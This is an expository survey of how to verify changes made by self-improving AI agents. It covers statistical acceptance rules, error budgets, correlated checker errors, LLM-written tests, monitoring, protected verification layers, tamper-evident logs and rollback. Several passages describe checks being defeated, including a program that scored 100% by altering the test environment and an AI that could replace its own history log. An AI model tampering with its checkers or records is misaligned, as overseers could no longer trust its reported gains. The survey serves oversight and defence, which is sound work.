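Scores vary by chance, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a change helped. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) ran an agent on 52 programming tasks. It solved 29 in a control setup and 36 in another run where it could propose edits to its own harness. No edit passed the acceptance rule in that second run, so Sengupta attributes the higher count to luck.

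Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one, and their results differ on 10 of 40 test questions. Each of the ten is equally likely to favour either version, so the new one scores higher 38% of the time. An AI that tests 40 such changes, scoring both versions afresh each time, and keeps every change that scores higher will keep about 15. It can also keep slightly harmful changes. If each of the ten questions has only a 45% chance of favouring the new version, that version is 2.5 percentage points worse on average but still scores higher 26% of the time.

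*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this effect on three small language models that solved school maths problems while another model kept rewriting their instructions. The acceptance rule used the same 40 problems throughout. It accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on average, although no real improvement was available. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy over the run, and the largest lost nothing. With three runs per model, the size of the loss is uncertain, but the rule clearly accepted too many useless changes. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the main methods for searching over harnesses all select on measured scores, so the problem is probably widespread.

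ZayxShawn's alternative treats each proposal as a series of bets. Both versions attempt the same problems, and only problems that exactly one version solves count, as a win for that version. A notional stake starts at 1, grows by half with each win for the new version and shrinks by half with each win for the old one. The rule accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it. When ZayxShawn planted one real improvement among noisy proposals, the rule accepted only that improvement.

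But the 1 in 20 chance applies to each proposal separately, so an AI that proposes 100 useless changes could still accept five on average.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

An *error budget* limits the risk over a whole series of changes. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use one to replace the proof that the original Gödel machine needed before each rewrite. The revised text of September 2026 sets out the procedure, known as SGM:

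1. **Propose.** The AI produces candidate changes and may screen them on development data in any way it likes.
2. **Freeze.** It picks one candidate. The candidate, the current version, the score, the method of drawing tasks and the statistical test must then stay fixed.
3. **Reserve.** The system numbers the test *k* and sets aside a part αₖ of the error budget before anyone sees a result.
4. **Test.** Both versions attempt the same freshly drawn tasks, and the system records the difference between their scores on each task.
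5. **Adopt or reject.** The candidate replaces the current version only if it passes the test at level αₖ. The system counts αₖ as spent even if the candidate fails or the test crashes.

Let *d* be the total budget. Each test has a probability of at most αₖ of accepting a change that does not improve the average score. If the levels add up to at most *d*, then

P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ *d*.

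The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The tests don't need to be independent, so the AI can use everything it learned from earlier tests to choose its next proposal.

One schedule that works for an unlimited number of tests is αₖ = *d*/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. The levels for the first *K* tests then add up to *d* × *K*/(*K* + 1), which is always less than *d*.

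The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The AI must choose the candidate before the system draws the test tasks. The system may draw them from the same pool each time, but then the guarantee covers only the average over that pool, and prolonged feedback from it may teach the AI to do well only there. The scoring method and the mix of tasks must stay the same from test to test, and the system must install the version it tested. The test, its data and the record of the budget must belong to a protected verification layer.

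A test of one trained model can justify adopting that model, but not the training code that produced it, because another training run with different random numbers gives a different model. To certify the code, each pair in the test has to consist of two new training runs, one with the old code and one with the new.

### How much evidence a test needs

If the candidate's true gain is *g*, and the developers accept a probability β of missing it, Wu and colleagues show that this many pairs are enough:

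*n* > (2/*g*²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

For a total budget of 0.05, a true gain of 0.02 (two percentage points) and a 90% chance of confirming it, the formula gives:

| Test | Level αₖ | Budget spent so far | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 59,000 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.033 | 69,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.045 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0495 | 126,000 |

Later tests are much stricter but need only about twice as many pairs. The size of the gain matters more, since halving it quadruples the number of pairs needed.

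The formula is conservative because it assumes only that each difference lies between −1 and 1. If each answer is either right or wrong, and the two versions differ on 10% of tasks, a standard approximation gives about 2,600 pairs for the first test. That is still 50 times as many tasks as Sengupta had, and a coding agent may need many minutes for each.

If a system can't collect more evidence for later tests, it will miss more and more good changes. In one model, Wu and colleagues limited each test to 512 pairs and considered a true gain of 0.10. Their test had a 24% chance of confirming this gain on the first attempt, 4.6% on the tenth and 1% on the fortieth. Even the best possible test would have only a 14.6% chance on the tenth. They also prove that a system with such a fixed limit will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually, but their proof gives no useful estimate of when.

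### Simulations and a training run

Wu and colleagues simulated a case in which they knew every true score, so they could count false acceptances exactly. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals, and its score is the share of estimates within a set tolerance. Every run starts with 16 intervals and has 40 rounds, each proposing a different number of intervals. Screening compares the current and proposed numbers on eight tasks. Some acceptance rules then require confirmation on up to 1,024 more tasks. The results are averages over 2,000 runs at each tolerance.

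| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Confirmation, 5% per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | SGM, 5% in total | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Confirmation, 5% per test | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
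| 0.0001 | SGM, 5% in total | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, screening alone wrongly accepted a change in most runs, but it finished less than two points behind the other methods with about a ninth as much testing. At the tighter tolerance, it did as well as the others. The simulation supports confirming changes on fresh data at the looser tolerance. It shows no benefit from a shared error budget at either tolerance, since a fixed 5% level for each test did equally well with fewer pairs.

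SGM and the fixed 5% level did differ in a second set of simulations, where SGM made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the fixed level. Nearly all the false acceptances SGM avoided were changes with no effect, and it also accepted fewer useful changes. When the largest possible gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.3 useful changes per run, against 1.3 for the fixed level. Over 40 rounds, avoiding these errors doesn't seem worth losing that many useful changes. The case for a shared budget is stronger for an AI that makes thousands of changes, because a fixed level per test then gives no useful limit on the total risk.

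Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on a real image classifier, with 25,000 pairs per test. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, gained 11.9 percentage points, and the system adopted it. The next candidate, trained from the adopted model, had looked 0.43 points better on the development images. On the fresh draws, only the candidate was right 401 times and only the current model was right 405 times, so the system rejected the candidate. Each test took about half a minute, after hours of training. This single run shows that the procedure works in practice, but running each test at a fixed 5% level would have led to the same two decisions.

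### Speed-ups and small losses

SGM's test is a poor fit for behaviour-preserving optimisation. A perfect speed-up leaves accuracy unchanged, so a test that requires higher accuracy should reject it. The developers can include speed in the score, but then a change that saves a lot of time can pass even if it lowers accuracy. Alternatively, they can test only that accuracy has not fallen by more than a tolerance ε.

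The second option needs a lot of evidence. With ε in place of *g*, the formula gives about 950,000 pairs to rule out a loss of half a percentage point at the first test, though far fewer if the versions rarely differ. Like rounding differences, permitted losses can also add up from version to version, and the remedy is again to compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous version. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical prediction software that calls this accumulation "bio-creep".

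### Rare, severe errors

More seriously, a higher average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a change to a coding agent raises its success rate by three percentage points but makes it delete the user's files on one task in 10,000. If the score counts a deletion as an ordinary failure, the deletions lower the average by at most 0.01 percentage points, and the change passes easily. A test with 2,600 pairs has a 77% chance of containing no deletion at all. If the agent handled a million tasks a day, it would delete the files of about 100 users daily. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

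Giving severe errors more weight helps in principle. If one deletion counts as 1,000 ordinary failures, the change lowers the average score by 0.07 and should fail. But a single difference can then be as large as 1,000 instead of 1, so the formula requires a million times as many pairs. Counting deletions separately takes fewer runs, since 30,000 without a deletion show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. This works only for disasters that somebody has anticipated. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends further safeguards for harnesses that change themselves, including safety rules that every version must obey, trial releases to a few users and a way to undo changes.

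### Safe Harness and SEA

An average can also hide losses on tasks that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, first released as *Safe Harness*, check for these separately. Let *Z* be the share of tasks on which the current agent fails, *L* the amount that better results on those tasks add to the average score, and *D* the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks it already solves. Then

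overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*) × *D*.

If the agent fails on 30% of tasks, with *L* = 0.05 and *D* ≤ 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.015. The rule accepts a change only if *L* is large enough, *D* is small enough and the overall gain stays positive after allowing for measurement error. As in SGM, adding up the error probabilities of the individual steps gives a guarantee for the whole run.

The rule counts all the change it permits on solved tasks as loss. If it lets *D* reach 0.05, it can't accept any change once the agent solves about 95% of tasks, even with perfect measurements. A second rule subtracts only the losses measured for the candidate, so it can accept changes beyond that point, but it needs more evidence as the remaining gains shrink. Because *D* is an average, one task in a thousand that goes from always solved to never solved adds only 0.001 to it.

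Cai and colleagues tested their approach on 288 proposed harness changes for data-science programming. About a third appeared to meet the target on separate audit tasks, but only two passed validation on 48 tasks. Extra runs of one rejected change confirmed a gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks, so the validation set was too small to recognise a good change. The target was also loose, because it required *L* to be at least 0.05 but let *D* reach 0.50. With those values, the formula guarantees an overall gain only for an agent that fails on more than 90% of tasks.

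Sengupta's system, SEA, builds on SGM to address edits that can change the data an agent later produces and learns from. Its test subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two versions' score distributions. The developers have to assume how large the penalty should be, and the test tolerates a small loss. Sengupta does not prove that the combination is safe.

Sengupta also found that the schedule *d*/[2*k* ln²(*k* + 1)] exceeds its error budget. Its levels add up to 1.69*d*, so a budget of 5% would allow about 8.5%. SEA divides by a larger constant to correct this.

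SEA's test was too slow to use in practice. A round took about 90 minutes, compared with seven for the rest of the system, so Sengupta switched it off in the full version. That version solved 34 of the 52 tasks, five more than the control. But a run that Sengupta considers equivalent to the control solved 36, so the five extra tasks are weak evidence that the system helps.

### Higher scores and new abilities

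Confirming a gain does not show why the new version scores higher. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. The new version may find the same solutions more often, it may routinely use help that was previously optional, or it may solve tasks for which the old system could never have submitted an acceptable answer. In Lu's terms, a system's *native reach* is the set of tasks it can solve with its default help, and its *closure frontier* is the set it can solve with any help its rules allow.

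Lu used small programs built from the logical operations AND, OR and XOR to distinguish searching more efficiently from being able to solve more tasks. A repair agent could change the operations, and a checker tested every possible input. One version of the agent tried candidates blindly, and the other used the checker's counterexamples to skip candidates they ruled out. In the largest setting, the blind version needed 1,094 checks on average and the other needed 10.4, but both could solve the same 2,187 tasks. With a limit of 35 checks, the blind version would solve 1.6% of the tasks and the other would solve all of them. A benchmark with that limit would show a very large gain even though the second version could not solve any task that the first could not solve with more checks.

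Widening the agent's permissions had a different effect. Suppose a program has four inputs and the old rules fix its last operation as AND, which joins a result from the first two inputs to a result from the last two. The task requires an output of 1 for the input 1, 1, 0, 0. The last two inputs are both 0, so they give 0 whichever operation the agent picks for them, and AND then makes the output 0. No search under the old rules could succeed, but allowing the agent to change the last operation to OR makes the task solvable.

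The distinction also applies to an AI that edits its own harness, although Lu's programs are tiny, the underlying logic is elementary, and no language model was involved. If an edit lets a coding agent use the network for the first time, a higher score on the old tasks is no evidence about what the agent will do with that access. The developers need new tasks that test network use and a specification of what the agent may do on the network.

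## Errors in the checks themselves

Every method in the last three sections depends on a checker, which is also software and can contain errors. When the AI that changes a program also writes its tests, the same false assumption can end up in both. For example, an AI may add the early exit to the scoring program because it assumes that no score exceeds 100. If it also tests only scores up to 100, every test will pass despite the error.

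### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and a change gets through only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors. If they miss the same errors, the pair still misses 10%.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the pair misses

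*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 this is 5.5%, so a correlation of one half removes half of the second checker's benefit.

Two checkers can make correlated mistakes even if neither copied anything from the other. Suppose one error in five is hard to spot, and each checker independently misses half of the hard errors and none of the easy ones. Each then misses 10% of all errors. If their misses were uncorrelated, both would miss the same error 1% of the time, but here they do so 5% of the time because the same errors are hard for both.

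### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each result. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson used human programmers to test the method's assumption that the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI.

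In the original experiment, 27 programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before being run on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

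Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those also got all one million inputs right. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when they came from different companies' agents or were written in different languages.

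The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs, mainly because two good programs could outvote a very bad one. But voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. A checker that recalculates a program's results is in effect a second version of that program, so it can't catch a mistake that both share.

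### Correlated errors between language models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how independently LLM-written programs fail, using twelve models, 224 contest problems and five programming languages. On average, a single program passed all tests 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Shared failures were more common on edge cases, where optimisations often go wrong. Several of the models are small or old, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest current ones.

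Most other measurements concern questions rather than code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often picked the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same company. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, found that every model it tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

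But the choice of models matters a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on hard science questions. Of the paired answers in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%, depending on the pair.

It is unclear whether the problem grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies used different measures and tasks. A company that wants to use a second model as a checker would do better to measure how much the two models overlap on the kinds of error it faces than to assume that models from different makers fail differently.

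### When the author writes the tests

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs, kept faulty ones whose faults were not too obvious, and asked the same models to write tests. Tests that a model wrote in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote after the faulty code in the same conversation. Several prompting techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, did not close the gap. Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they ran explained it, so the most likely cause is that the models took the tests' expected results from the faulty code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar effect. When models saw buggy code, only about 3% of their tests exposed the bug.

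Tests can be wrong even when the model writing them cannot see the code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from specifications alone. Depending on the model, the suites rejected between 13% and 84% of the wrong programs that the same model had written. They accepted the correct human-written program in only 30% to 56% of cases. The first range is rough because it is based on 7 to 20 code repositories per model.

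Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, separated the effect of a fresh conversation from that of a different model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. The researchers then ran the tests against 46 deliberately faulty versions. The tests Claude wrote alongside the code detected 85% of the faults. Those from a second instance of the same model, which wrote some tests from the specification before seeing the code and added more afterwards, detected 95%. The first instance had often handled a subtle point correctly without testing it. For example, the key that stops a service from charging a repeated payment twice should belong to the user, not to one login session. The first instance's code did this correctly, but its tests would not have detected a later edit that broke it.

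GPT-5.5 in the second role detected 85%, no more than the original author. A fresh start helped in this test, but using a different provider did not. The test covered only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task.

If the second instance's tests had controlled the release, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Much of this was the researchers' mistake. Their testing software called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed on all programs, including correct ones. Claude, acting as the author, exposed the fault by refusing to change its code and explaining why the tests had failed. With the software repaired, the tests would still have blocked 8 of the 15 runs. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open.

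### Checks that raise no alarm

Other checks run alongside a program after release to detect when it stops working. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, November 2026) examined how well agents write such checks. The agents, mainly OpenAI's Codex, wrote programs for three computer games, for adjusting the number of servers behind a simulated service, and for compiling daily reports from a set of simulated apps called AppWorld. They improved each program over several rounds of feedback. For some program formats, their instructions also included writing checks on whatever the program's rules relied on.

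The researchers then ran the programs without the agents while changing the environment, for example by delaying an observation or altering what an action did. They kept only changes that left the task possible. A program counted as failing if its score fell below half the original. The table shows how many of these failures Codex's checks did not detect. For comparison, it includes a simple rule that raises an alarm when a program's number of successes falls below half its usual average.

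| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adjusting servers | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld reports | 28 | 89% | Not applicable |
| Craftax (game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

The rule does not work in AppWorld because a program there cannot observe whether its report is correct.

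In the video game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the program had nothing to check and raised no alarm, even though rescues had fallen to zero.

The agents could fix most of the failures their checks had missed. The researchers asked them to repair every failure without telling them what had changed. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 undetected failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include failures of programs that had no checks. Two weaker models could rarely repair their server programs.

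Cao and colleagues also replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Programs that failed achieved 35% of their normal total if the agent was never called, 46% if their own checks called it, and 86% if it was called on the day of the change. A perfect repairer that waited for the programs' own checks would have gained only about one percentage point more than Codex did.

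Much of Codex's weakness came from its instructions. The researchers had Codex write new programs, and for some of them explained that it would be called back only if a check failed. With this explanation, the share of failures missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Of the programs written with the explanation, all those for Seaquest checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, and those for AppWorld compared the answers to independent requests. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of AppWorld failures. When the researchers instead told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal episodes.

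The percentages for the standard checks are uncertain, because a few changes to the environment caused most of the failures. For Seaquest, the 95% confidence interval around 52% runs from 32% to 71%. For AppWorld, Cao and colleagues chose the definition of failure after seeing early results, but they set it in advance for the replication that gave 95%.

These programs failed because their surroundings changed, not because an AI had edited them, so the study is only indirectly relevant to errors an AI introduces into its own software. It is most relevant to dormant errors, such as the early exit in the scoring program. Suppose that program also checks, each time it reads a higher score, that `top` rises to match. On the list 100, 104, it stops before it reads 104, so the check would raise no alarm, like the diver check.

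### Generating verifiers

An AI that improves its own software needs a checker for every kind of task, and people can't write them all by hand. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a coding agent writes the checker, which they call a verifier. The agent receives the task and its initial environment, but not a reference solution or any of the attempts the checker will judge, so it can't copy its expectations from faulty code.

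Veritas gives the agent three kinds of help. The first is a list of the evidence the verifier will have when it runs. If a task is to cancel a booking, for instance, the database is better evidence than an agent's statement that the booking is cancelled. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules for requirements that are often missing from task descriptions, such as asking for confirmation before a refund. The third is a set of nine short principles for avoiding common faults, such as rejecting a correct answer because its form differs from the expected one.

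The researchers compared the generated verifiers with the benchmarks' official ones, after removing official verdicts that failed a series of checks. They measured agreement using Cohen's κ, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. All the harnesses used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
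| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The last two rows are the better guide, because the researchers designed Veritas using tasks from the first two benchmarks. If half of all attempts were correct and the verifier accepted half, a κ of 0.47 would mean that about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. The generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct work, so an AI that relied on them would discard many good changes.

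Many of the wrong attempts were damaged copies of correct solutions, such as a repair with one line missing. The results therefore don't show whether a verifier would catch a mistake that its own model tends to make.

Verifiers written by people also have faults. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed, but a later audit found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

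### Who may change the checker

Zhang and colleagues also cite a program that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three benchmarks. The official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the program could modify, and relied on the output. As with the flawed evaluation code at Sakana, a better set of tests would not have been enough, because the program could interfere with the testing.

The remedy is a protected verification layer. Wu and colleagues define it as containing the evaluation code, access to the test data, the acceptance rule and the record of past tests, none of which a change under evaluation can bypass or rewrite. In practice, the AI could submit its change to a separate machine it has no permission to alter. That machine would fetch the checker from its own store and run it on a clean copy. Sion and April recommend returning only a failing input and a description of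 what went wrong, so the AI cannot fit its program to the tests.

This arrangement requires extra machines and slows down debugging. It also leaves errors in the checker in place until somebody corrects them, so people still have to be able to change the checker.

Wu and colleagues argue that a change to the checker needs its own justification, which approval under the old rules does not provide. Löb's theorem would also limit what an old proof checker could establish about stronger rules. Sion and April propose three kinds of independence that help decide who should be in charge of the checker. The verifier should not share the author's conversation or notes, the author's system should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier's objective should not depend on the change being accepted.

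An AI may draft a new checker, but people who did not propose it should decide whether to approve it. They can first run the old and new checkers on a stored collection of good and faulty changes. If the new checker accepts a faulty change that the old one rejects, that is a reason to refuse the new one. The collection covers only known errors, so somebody also has to read the new checker.

### Rebuilding and keeping records

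Even a sound checker of source code can miss a fault that exists only in the compiled program. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that inserts a hidden flaw into a particular program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it also adds the code that inserts the flaw. None of this appears in the source code of either program. Thompson's example was deliberate, but a compiler that mistranslates part of its own source could pass on an accidental fault in a similar way.

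David A. Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling*, published in 2005, uses a second compiler of different origin to expose such faults. Suppose the suspect compiler has source code *S*, and its executable is the one it produces when it compiles *S* itself. The test has three steps:

1. Compile *S* with the independent compiler. The result is a new compiler, *X*.
2. Compile *S* again, this time with *X*. The result is *Y*.
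3. Compare *Y* with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

Different compilers produced *X* and the suspect executable, so their machine code differs. But if both are faithful translations of *S*, they must produce the same output from the same input. A difference in the third step points to a hidden fault, or to something harmless such as a date stored in the file. A match shows that the suspect executable corresponds to its source, unless the independent compiler has the same fault.

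The method requires a second compiler that can compile *S*, and builds that give the same result every time. It can't find errors in *S* itself. If an AI adds a mistake to the source of its own compiler, every rebuild will reproduce it.

Trained models are much harder to rebuild. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, notes that the weights depend on the code, the data, the random numbers, the hardware and the order in which machines finish their work. Even making a model give identical output each time it runs cut the number of requests it could process by about 62% in one early implementation and about 34% in a later one. Retraining a large model to check it would take far more computation, so Hatta proposes starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of a training run.

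He also proposes a signed log that a self-improving system can add to but not delete from. It would contain every intermediate version of the model, every change the system made to its training code and every dataset it generated. One way to protect the log is to include in each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that anyone who altered entry 40 would have to recalculate all the later fingerprints. The company also has to keep the signing key and a copy of the latest fingerprint where the AI can't reach them, or the AI could replace the whole log.

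A log preserves the history that people need to find the first failing version and to tell inherited errors from those the AI introduced itself, but it doesn't show whether a change was correct. Its main drawback is that each saved version of a large model takes up a lot of storage space.

### Gradual release, monitoring and rollback

Some errors will get past every check, so a company also has to limit the harm they do. A gradual release does this by giving the new version to only a small share of users at first. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and an error affects one request in 10,000. A full release would cause about 100 failures a day, while a release to 1% of traffic would cause about one. But the smaller release also produces less evidence of the error, and there is a 37% chance that no failure occurs on the first day. Anthropic's trial release to a small group missed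 the fault that dropped Claude's most likely tokens.

Monitoring should measure outcomes as directly as possible. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the simple rule on successes worked well in the three tasks where the programs' own checks did badly and success was visible. It raised false alarms for at most 11% of the programs that still worked after a change. A more general monitor, which looked for any departure from normal records, missed 5% of failures in Seaquest, 18% in Kangaroo and none in the server task. But it raised false alarms for more than half of the programs that still worked, and few teams will keep using such a monitor for long if each alarm takes an engineer an afternoon to investigate.

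Once a monitor finds a problem, the fastest remedy is usually *rollback*, which means returning to a stored version. The team needs the old code, weights and settings, and stored data that the old version can still read. Rollback also removes any good changes made since that version and brings back inherited errors that the AI had repaired.

A later fix can't undo what the software has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or leaking data. Deleted files can be restored only if somebody kept a copy. Wu and colleagues add that the computing time is lost, along with any improvements the system might have found if it had taken a different path. If the faulty version trained a model, the company has to retrain that model and examine any later model that learned from its output.

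An error in the checker takes the most work to reverse. If the error entered at version 40 and the team notices it at version 60, restoring the old checker protects only future changes. The team also has to recheck the twenty changes accepted in between, one by one and in order, because later ones may depend on earlier ones that should have failed.
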